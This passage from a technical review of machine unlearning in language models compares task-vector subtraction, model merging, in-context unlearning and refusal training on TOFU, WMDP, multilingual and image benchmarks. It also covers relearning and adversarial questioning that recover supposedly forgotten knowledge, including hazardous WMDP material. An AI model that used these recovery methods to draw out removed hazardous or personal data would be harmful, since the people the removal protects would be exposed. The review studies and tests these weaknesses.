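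Si and colleagues say that merging needs no additional training. That holds only if someone has already trained a model on the material to be forgotten. Otherwise the developer has to train a copy of the model on that material before subtracting what the copy learned.

CPEM applies the same idea to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, giving W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the shorter side of B and A is 8, this means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 17 million. To make the model unlearn, the developer reverses the sign of B, which gives W − BA. Reversing the signs of both matrices would leave BA unchanged.

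Subtraction can't run away as gradient ascent does, since the task vector has a fixed length. But it can still remove too much. Cai and colleagues looked at the 30 weights with the largest values in a negated task vector for two TOFU authors. For most of them, the change also pushed the model towards forgetting the authors it was supposed to remember. Their remedy scales the change to each weight by

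|g_f| / (|g_f| + |g_r|)

where g_f and g_r are the weight's gradients on the forget set and the retain set. If a weight has gradients of 0.3 and 0.1, the method subtracts 75% of its task vector. If they are the other way round, it subtracts 25%.

The results below are averages over the three TOFU tasks for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Forget quality is on a logarithmic scale, where 0 is a perfect match with the retrained reference model. The last column measures how readily the model completes retain-set answers word for word.

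| Model | Forget quality (log) | Model utility | Retain-set extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | −11.8 | 0.599 | 0.737 |
| Retrained reference | 0 | 0.596 | 0.748 |
| NPO with retain set | −3.5 | 0.493 | 0.316 |
| Plain subtraction | −6.2 | 0.495 | 0.207 |
| Per-weight subtraction | −0.7 | 0.556 | 0.376 |

Scaling each weight separately beats both plain subtraction and NPO on all three measures. However, the model still has only about half the reference model's recall of the other authors, a loss that the utility score largely does not reflect.

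Other researchers now use merging to complete unlearning after training. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry in an unlearning contest with 26 teams. The team trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with NPO and a retain set, one of which forgot too much and the other too little, and then merged them. TIES, the merging technique, first discards the smallest changes. For each weight, it then picks the direction with the larger total change and averages only the changes in that direction. If training raised a weight by 0.4 in one model and lowered it by 0.1 in the other, the merged model raises it by 0.4.

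To check the balance, they used an attack that infers from a model's loss whether a text was in its training data. A score of 0.5 means the attack does no better than guessing, and a score far from 0.5 in either direction reveals information about whether the text was in the training data. The two models scored 0.022 and 0.818, and the merged model scored 0.501. The merged model's overall score was 0.806, compared with 0.481 and 0.504 for the two models.

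The entry lost this balance on the organizers' hidden data, where it scored only 0.048 out of 1 on the same kind of attack. It came second overall with 0.487, behind the winner's 0.706. Xu and colleagues also asked the merged model 50 common-knowledge questions, and it scored 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original. When asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in, it answered with a string of sixes. They blame the training, which rewarded the model for avoiding answers but never showed it a better one.

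Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearningSoup*, use merging to reduce trial and error. Small changes in a method's settings can greatly change its results, and good settings for one model often fail on another. The training loss is a poor guide to choosing settings, because it keeps improving after the model has started to get worse. Yang and colleagues therefore train a few versions and search among weighted averages of their parameters. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, one NPO run takes about 20 minutes, while testing a mixture on one measure takes about three seconds. They report that finding good settings becomes 2.4 to 3.3 times as efficient.

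### In-context unlearning

ICUL needs only an API. To make a model behave as if it had never seen a particular film review, the developer does three things:

1. takes the review and flips its label, for example from positive to negative;
2. adds several other reviews with their correct labels;
3. puts all of these in the prompt, followed by the user's question.

Si and colleagues warn that ICUL "does not fundamentally erase harmful knowledge stored internally in the model". They also expect it to work poorly if the model is bad at learning from examples, or if the question differs a lot from the example to be forgotten. ICUL also creates a privacy problem, since a company using it to honor a deletion request would have to keep the data it had promised to delete in order to include it in the prompt.

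In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) compared ICUL with five later methods on TOFU. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 200 authors and applied every method to the resulting model. TOFU's questions have no labels to flip, so their version of ICUL shows the model a wrong answer to the question. SPUL, the other prompt-based method, trains a short list of numbers that the model processes as if it were part of the prompt. SimNPO is a simpler form of NPO, and AltPO adds training on plausible alternative answers, much as the Harry Potter method does. The table gives their results for plain questions that don't try to trick the model.

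| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors | Model utility, 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 0.494 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 0.529 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 0.495 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 | 0.496 |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.228 |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 | 0.445 |

ICUL's score fell as the forget set grew, but only because the test had ten times as many questions. Calculating backwards from the scores with TOFU's formula gives gaps of 0.20, 0.125 and 0.12 between ICUL's truth ratios and those of the reference model, so the gap shrank. ICUL's results therefore don't support Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that the prompt-based methods deteriorate with larger forget sets. ICUL is still clearly worse than NPO, whose gap with 20 authors is about 0.04.

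NPO's scores also need caution. Cai and colleagues also tested it on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and the average forget quality they measured, with or without a retain set, was equivalent to a p-value of less than 0.02. The most likely explanation is the sensitivity to settings that Yang and colleagues describe. If so, a ranking of methods partly reflects how well each team tuned them.

### How well the classification holds up

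The survey's three families differ in what a developer needs access to: the model's weights, other trained versions of the model, or only a prompt. Later researchers have grouped methods in similar ways, though not always because of the survey. Gupta and colleagues divide methods into prompt-based and fine-tuning-based, and Cai and colleagues separate training from task arithmetic, but neither paper cites Si and colleagues. *Negative Preference Optimization* cites the survey as a review of the field, but it describes many of the methods by the loss terms they combine.

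The first family, parameter optimization, was always mixed, and RMU makes this more obvious. RMU belongs to it because it trains the model's weights, and Gupta and colleagues put it with the fine-tuning methods. But it works on the model's activations, as does DEPN, which doesn't train the model at all. The family therefore includes methods that make an answer improbable, replace it, switch off neurons or scramble the model's internal processing, and a developer would expect these to fail in different ways. The boundaries between families have also blurred. The SemEval entry uses parameter optimization and then merging, and SPUL involves training but leaves the model's weights unchanged.

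The main alternative is to sort methods by what they achieve. For example, gradient ascent and the Harry Potter method both belong to the survey's first family, but fall into different classes under Yoon and colleagues' terms. Sorting by outcome is closer to what someone requesting a deletion wants to know, but it is harder to do, because a method's procedure doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone. Si and colleagues ask whether knowledge is gone only for in-context unlearning. By warning that this method erases nothing, they imply that changing the weights does erase knowledge, which later attempts to recover "forgotten" knowledge have given good reason to doubt.

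## The challenges the survey listed and what later work found

### Damage outside the test set

Si and colleagues end their survey with a short list of open problems. The first is that unlearning may destroy knowledge that nobody tested, especially if deletion requests keep arriving. Researchers had checked most methods on only a small retain set, and a model can pass that check while losing knowledge the set doesn't cover.

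In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of damage by having models forget four real topics in sequence: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. They turned 25 facts about each topic into direct questions, reverse questions that state the fact and ask for the topic, and indirect questions that never name the topic. Every question had 15 wordings, and a fact counted as forgotten only if none of them elicited it. Other questions tested knowledge the models should keep, on subjects ranging from closely related to remote. For the Challenger disaster, the most closely related questions are about the shuttle itself, such as the year it first flew.

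The table gives percentages for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct after unlearning was applied to all four topics. PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimization problem, while JensUn and JensUn++ train the model to refuse.

| Method | Target facts still known | Gibberish answers about the targets | Closest retained facts | Most distant retained facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 95.0 | 0.4 | 44.0 | 57.2 | 58.0 |
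| Gradient difference | 38.0 | 84.1 | 17.3 | 47.0 | 57.2 |
| NPO | 29.0 | 25.3 | 24.0 | 45.4 | 58.2 |
| PDU | 33.0 | 79.6 | 30.7 | 56.4 | 58.5 |
| JensUn | 14.0 | 77.2 | 25.3 | 53.0 | 58.9 |
| JensUn++ | 3.0 | 0.0 | 38.7 | 54.6 | 57.8 |

MMLU scores stayed within a point of the original for every method, while accuracy on the closest retained facts fell by between 5 and 27 points. With NPO, accuracy fell by 12 points even on the most distant facts. A developer who looked only at MMLU would have missed this damage, so the survey was right to warn about untested damage.

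The evidence that repeated requests make the damage worse is weaker. When the same model was made to forget only the Challenger disaster, NPO lowered average accuracy on all the retain questions by 11 points. After four topics, the average loss was 10 points. Gradient difference lowered accuracy by about 6 points in both cases. The comparison is rough because the four-topic figure averages over topics with different questions, but it suggests that most of the harm comes with the first request. Four requests are also far fewer than a large company would receive.

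JensUn++, the method that Peleg and colleagues propose, did the least damage to the closest facts. It compares probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions p and q lie from their average m:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)

Unlike KL divergence, this measure can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, so the loss can't grow without limit as it does in gradient ascent. On the retain set, training keeps the model's probabilities close to the original ones. On the forget set, it moves them towards a fixed refusal. It also teaches the model to stop and refuse after it has started giving the forgotten answer.

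### Other languages

Si and colleagues also ask whether knowledge unlearned in English stays unlearned in German or Chinese, since a multilingual model represents many languages in one shared space. There was already some reason to doubt that it does, because the model made to unlearn Harry Potter still described Harry Potter in Russian.

Gupta and colleagues tested this by translating 40 questions about two forgotten TOFU authors into seven languages. They asked the translated questions to models unlearned with NPO, SimNPO, AltPO and RMU, and counted 33 leaks in 1,116 answers, or about 3%. German had the highest leak rate, at 10% for every method, while Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had no leaks.

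Those zeros probably result more from the scoring than from the models. An answer counted as a leak if its ROUGE-L score, which measures the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference answer, was above 0.3. Gupta and colleagues describe translating the questions but not the reference answers. A correct answer in Arabic script shares no words with an English sentence, so it would score zero. Translating the reference answers might not have helped, because a widely used ROUGE program by default discards every character except unaccented Latin letters and digits.

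The measure can also count false answers as leaks. One reference answer reads "Author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti is male". If a model replied in German that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti "ist eine Frau" (is a woman), four of the seven words in each sentence would match, all of them parts of the name. The score would be 4/7, or 0.57, which is high enough to count as a leak. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the threshold against human judgment. They also give no multilingual scores for the model before unlearning. The model was trained on facts about these authors only in English, so it may never have been able to answer in Hindi.

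Peleg and colleagues avoided the word-matching problem by using a language model as the judge. When they added unseen test questions, some in French and Spanish, the share of target facts still known rose by at most two percentage points. This is better evidence that unlearning can carry over between languages, but it covers only two languages besides English, both closely related to it and written in the same alphabet.

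### Images

A model that accepts images may be able to answer questions about a thing from its picture or from its name, and unlearning may affect only one of these abilities. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested nine unlearning methods on real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. They asked about each one with a picture and no name, and again with the name and no picture.

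RMU produced the clearest gap between picture and text questions. On Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model for text and images, it reduced accuracy from 88.8% to 2.5% on picture questions but only from 86.3% to 83.9% on text questions. The model kept the knowledge but could no longer connect it to the picture. Gradient difference reduced accuracy to 13.9% on picture questions and 31.1% on text questions. It also did more harm to retained concepts, reducing accuracy on picture questions about them from 86.7% to 56.7%.

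Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) found in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* that image benchmarks can be faulty before any unlearning begins. MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions. If a researcher randomly splits the rows into a forget set and a retain set, about half the questions in the forget set also appear in the retain set, so the model is trained to both forget and remember them.

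After removing such errors, they compared 234 unlearned models with retrained reference models. In 170 of them, accuracy on the retained data stayed at 70% or more. Of these 170, 132 were closer to the reference than the original model was in accuracy on the forget and retain sets, but 159 were further from it in their internal activations. Most of these updates therefore brought the model's accuracy closer to the reference without making its internal state more similar.

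Some of the forgetting also depended on the order of the answer options. In another experiment, with models trained on shuffled options, Khan and colleagues reordered the options of forgotten questions from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. The unlearned models answered 25% correctly, compared with 6% for the retrained reference. Both scores are low for a multiple-choice test, so the gap between them matters more than either score.

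### A topic and its neighbors

The third problem the survey lists is how to remove a topic while keeping the model's basic understanding of language about it. Peleg and colleagues show how this can fail. They asked models that had unlearned the Challenger disaster which letter in "Challenger" is the first to appear a second time. The original model correctly answered "L", but the model unlearned with RMU repeated the word "Answer". It did this wherever the capitalized word appeared, but not when "challenger" was in lower case. RMU had apparently tied the forgetting to the string "Challenger" rather than to the disaster.

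In this experiment, the training data had contained the word "Challenger" only in the forget set. When Peleg and colleagues added retain questions that used the same words or sentence patterns for other subjects, most methods improved, with RMU the exception. For gradient difference, average accuracy on the retain questions rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, compared with 51.1% before unlearning. With either set of training data, for every target fact, at least one question could still draw it out. This test is strict, and the reverse questions make it stricter because a model can answer them all correctly by guessing "Challenger". But direct and indirect questions alone still recovered 68% of the facts.

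Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, look for the same problem inside the model. TRIAGE measures how sensitive the loss on a group of texts is to each weight. For weight i, the sensitivity is

F_i = average over the texts of (gradient of the loss with respect to weight i)²

The measure then compares the whole list of sensitivities before and after unlearning:

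shift = ‖F_before − F_after‖ ÷ ‖F_before‖ × 100%

If a model has two weights with sensitivities of 3 and 4, the list of sensitivities has length 5. If unlearning changes them to 3 and 3, the difference has length 1, which is a shift of 20%. The adjacency gap is the shift on the forget set minus the shift on related material that the model should keep. A large positive gap means unlearning changed the model mainly where the developer intended.

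With WMDP as the target, RMU shifted Llama-3.1-8B's sensitivities by 7.05% on hazardous text, 6.04% on adjacent biology and computing text, and 0.24% on Wikipedia text. Of the twelve methods, only RMU both clearly changed the model and shifted hazardous text more than adjacent text. But the difference is one percentage point, and the margin of error on the adjacent figure is itself 1.19 points. For biology alone, the difference disappears, with shifts of 5.98% on hazardous text and 6.03% on adjacent text. A separate check in the same paper gives 5.66% and 4.81%. RMU clearly spares unrelated text, but these figures are weak evidence that it spares adjacent subjects.

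RMU looks somewhat better on ordinary test scores. The model lost 48% of its accuracy on WMDP and 28% on the MMLU questions about virology, college biology and computer security. Across the twelve methods, the adjacency gap in sensitivities had almost no correlation with the gap in test scores (−0.13). DPO, a preference-training method, shifted sensitivities by 17.8% on adjacent text and 7.6% on the target, yet accuracy on the adjacent questions fell by only 6.6%. Ataee and Triantafillou say that the gap in sensitivities may reveal damage the questions missed, or may not affect behavior. Until someone establishes which, a developer should give more weight to the test scores.

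Chew and colleagues argue that some damage is unavoidable when a model learned the target during its original training. Suppose its score on the target must fall by γ, and moving the weights by one unit can change that score by at most K. The weights must then move at least γ/K. Suppose also that the move can improve other knowledge by at most ε per unit of distance, but carries a penalty of μ/2 times the distance squared. If ε is small enough, the loss of other knowledge is at least

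μγ²/(2K²) − εγ/K

With γ = 1, K = 2, μ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the minimum loss is 0.125 − 0.05, or 0.075. The derivation is sound, but the result depends mostly on the penalty term, which is based on the assumption that any large enough movement of the weights harms other knowledge. That assumption is close to what the argument is meant to prove, and Chew and colleagues concede that it is strong.

In their experiments, knowledge a model had recently acquired by fine-tuning collapsed much faster than knowledge from its original training, under the same training settings. Good results on TOFU's invented authors may therefore overstate how well a method would remove knowledge of a real person.

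### Larger models

Si and colleagues note that most early work used small language models, and that only the methods of Yao and colleagues and of Eldan and Russinovich had begun to address models such as Llama 2. Later studies have used larger models, but few have tested how model size affects unlearning.

In TRIAGE, RMU clearly changed three models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters but had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B, which at first suggests that model size is an obstacle. Qwen3-32B's sensitivities shifted by no more than 0.09% on any group of texts, while Zephyr-7B's shifted by more than 20% on the hazardous and adjacent texts.

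The set-up doesn't support that conclusion. Ataee and Triantafillou list one group of settings for each method and use it for every model. For RMU, they use the push and retain weight that Li and colleagues had chosen for Zephyr-7B. Activations differ in size between models, so a push that is strong in Zephyr may be negligible in Qwen. Adaptive RMU, a variant that scales the push to the model's own activations, raised Qwen's perplexity on the hazardous text about a thousandfold, while plain RMU raised it by at most 35%. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a higher value means the model predicts the text less well.)

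Qwen was also the only model the researchers loaded with 4-bit weights, which are compressed to save memory. The compression is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because NPO, SimNPO and DPO did change the compressed model. And Li and colleagues had already used RMU to bring the slightly larger Yi-34B close to chance on WMDP biology.

Chew and colleagues show that which method performs better can depend on the learning rate. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, another model for text and images, RMU clearly beat KL minimization at a learning rate of 0.00001, but KL minimization won by a wide margin at 0.00005. Testing the effect of scale fairly would require tuning each method separately for models of several sizes from the same family.

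### Models behind an API

For closed models such as GPT-4, the survey says only that methods that need no internal access are important. People without access to the weights have two main options. They can add instructions or examples to the prompt, as ICUL does, or check each answer with a filter before a user sees it.

Either can support the claim that people using a particular product are less likely to see certain material, but not the claim that the model has forgotten it. Another customer of the same API will get the original model. Yoon and colleagues call this suppression. Unlike most of the methods above, a filter leaves the model's other knowledge intact, although a crude one may still block harmless answers about a related subject.

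The problem is also narrower than the survey suggests. Someone who wants personal data removed from a closed model will normally ask the company that owns it, which has the weights. Prompt-only methods matter mainly to businesses that build products on another company's model.

### Can the knowledge come back?

The survey's list omits the possibility that the knowledge remains in the model and can easily be recovered, which is a problem for every unlearning method that changes the weights. Relearning experiments test for this by training an unlearned model a little more and measuring how much of its old score it regains.

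Ataee and Triantafillou applied the same small amount of retraining to eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on WMDP rose by 27 percentage points for the RMU version and by 30 for the Adaptive RMU version. Judging from the other figures in the paper, RMU had removed between 27 and 30 points, so retraining restored almost all of the lost accuracy. Li and colleagues had seen a similar recovery in 2024, but only for cybersecurity.

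RMU's gain after retraining must have come mostly from knowledge the model already had, rather than from relearning the material. Three of the eleven methods had barely changed the model, and the same retraining raised their scores by at most 0.6 points, which suggests that it taught the model very little.

Three other methods seemed to resist relearning, with gains of about one point or less: gradient ascent, gradient difference and LoKU+FILA. But all three had also damaged the model's general abilities so badly that it couldn't answer ordinary questions, so these results are weak evidence of durable forgetting.

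Ataee and Triantafillou also report that methods with larger internal shifts on the target recovered more, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Part of this correlation comes from the comparison itself, because a method that removed nothing cannot recover anything.

Peleg and colleagues' results with JensUn++ are more encouraging. In their sequential experiment, the model still produced none of the target facts from the first three topics after it had trained on the fourth. When they unlearned all four topics at once and then trained the models further on the retain set, JensUn++ models produced fewer target facts than those trained with any competing method, on all three models tested. But this test is easier than TRIAGE's, because Peleg and colleagues retrained on material the model was supposed to keep, whereas Ataee and Triantafillou used text from the forget set. JensUn++ also works by training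 the model to refuse, so its results show that refusals can last, but they don't show that the facts have been removed from the weights.

Unlearned information can sometimes be recovered without retraining. Gupta and colleagues found that adversarial questioning succeeded 73% to 84% of the time against four unlearned models, compared with 87.5% before unlearning. These rates are probably inexact, because an automated judge decided what counted as a success, and it agreed with a human on only seven of ten sample answers. In two of the other three, the judge counted a plausible but false answer as a leak. The questioning might therefore also have a success rate well above zero against a model never trained on information about the authors in the questions, but Gupta and colleagues did not test one. Even so, the SimNPO model gave one author's birthplace word for word despite a forget quality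 of 0.999.

### Knowledge outside the weights

All of these experiments test a model on its own. Many chatbots also search a collection of documents before they answer, or keep notes from earlier conversations, and unlearning changes neither the documents nor the notes. If a company makes its model forget a customer's address but leaves the address in a searchable file, the chatbot can still look it up and repeat it.

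A retrained reference model would do the same, since it can also read a document it is given. A model can therefore meet the strictest definition of unlearning while the product built on it still reveals the information. To honor the customer's request, the company must also delete the address from its files and saved conversations. Dangerous knowledge is harder to remove this way because a chatbot that can search the web may find the same facts in documents the company doesn't control.
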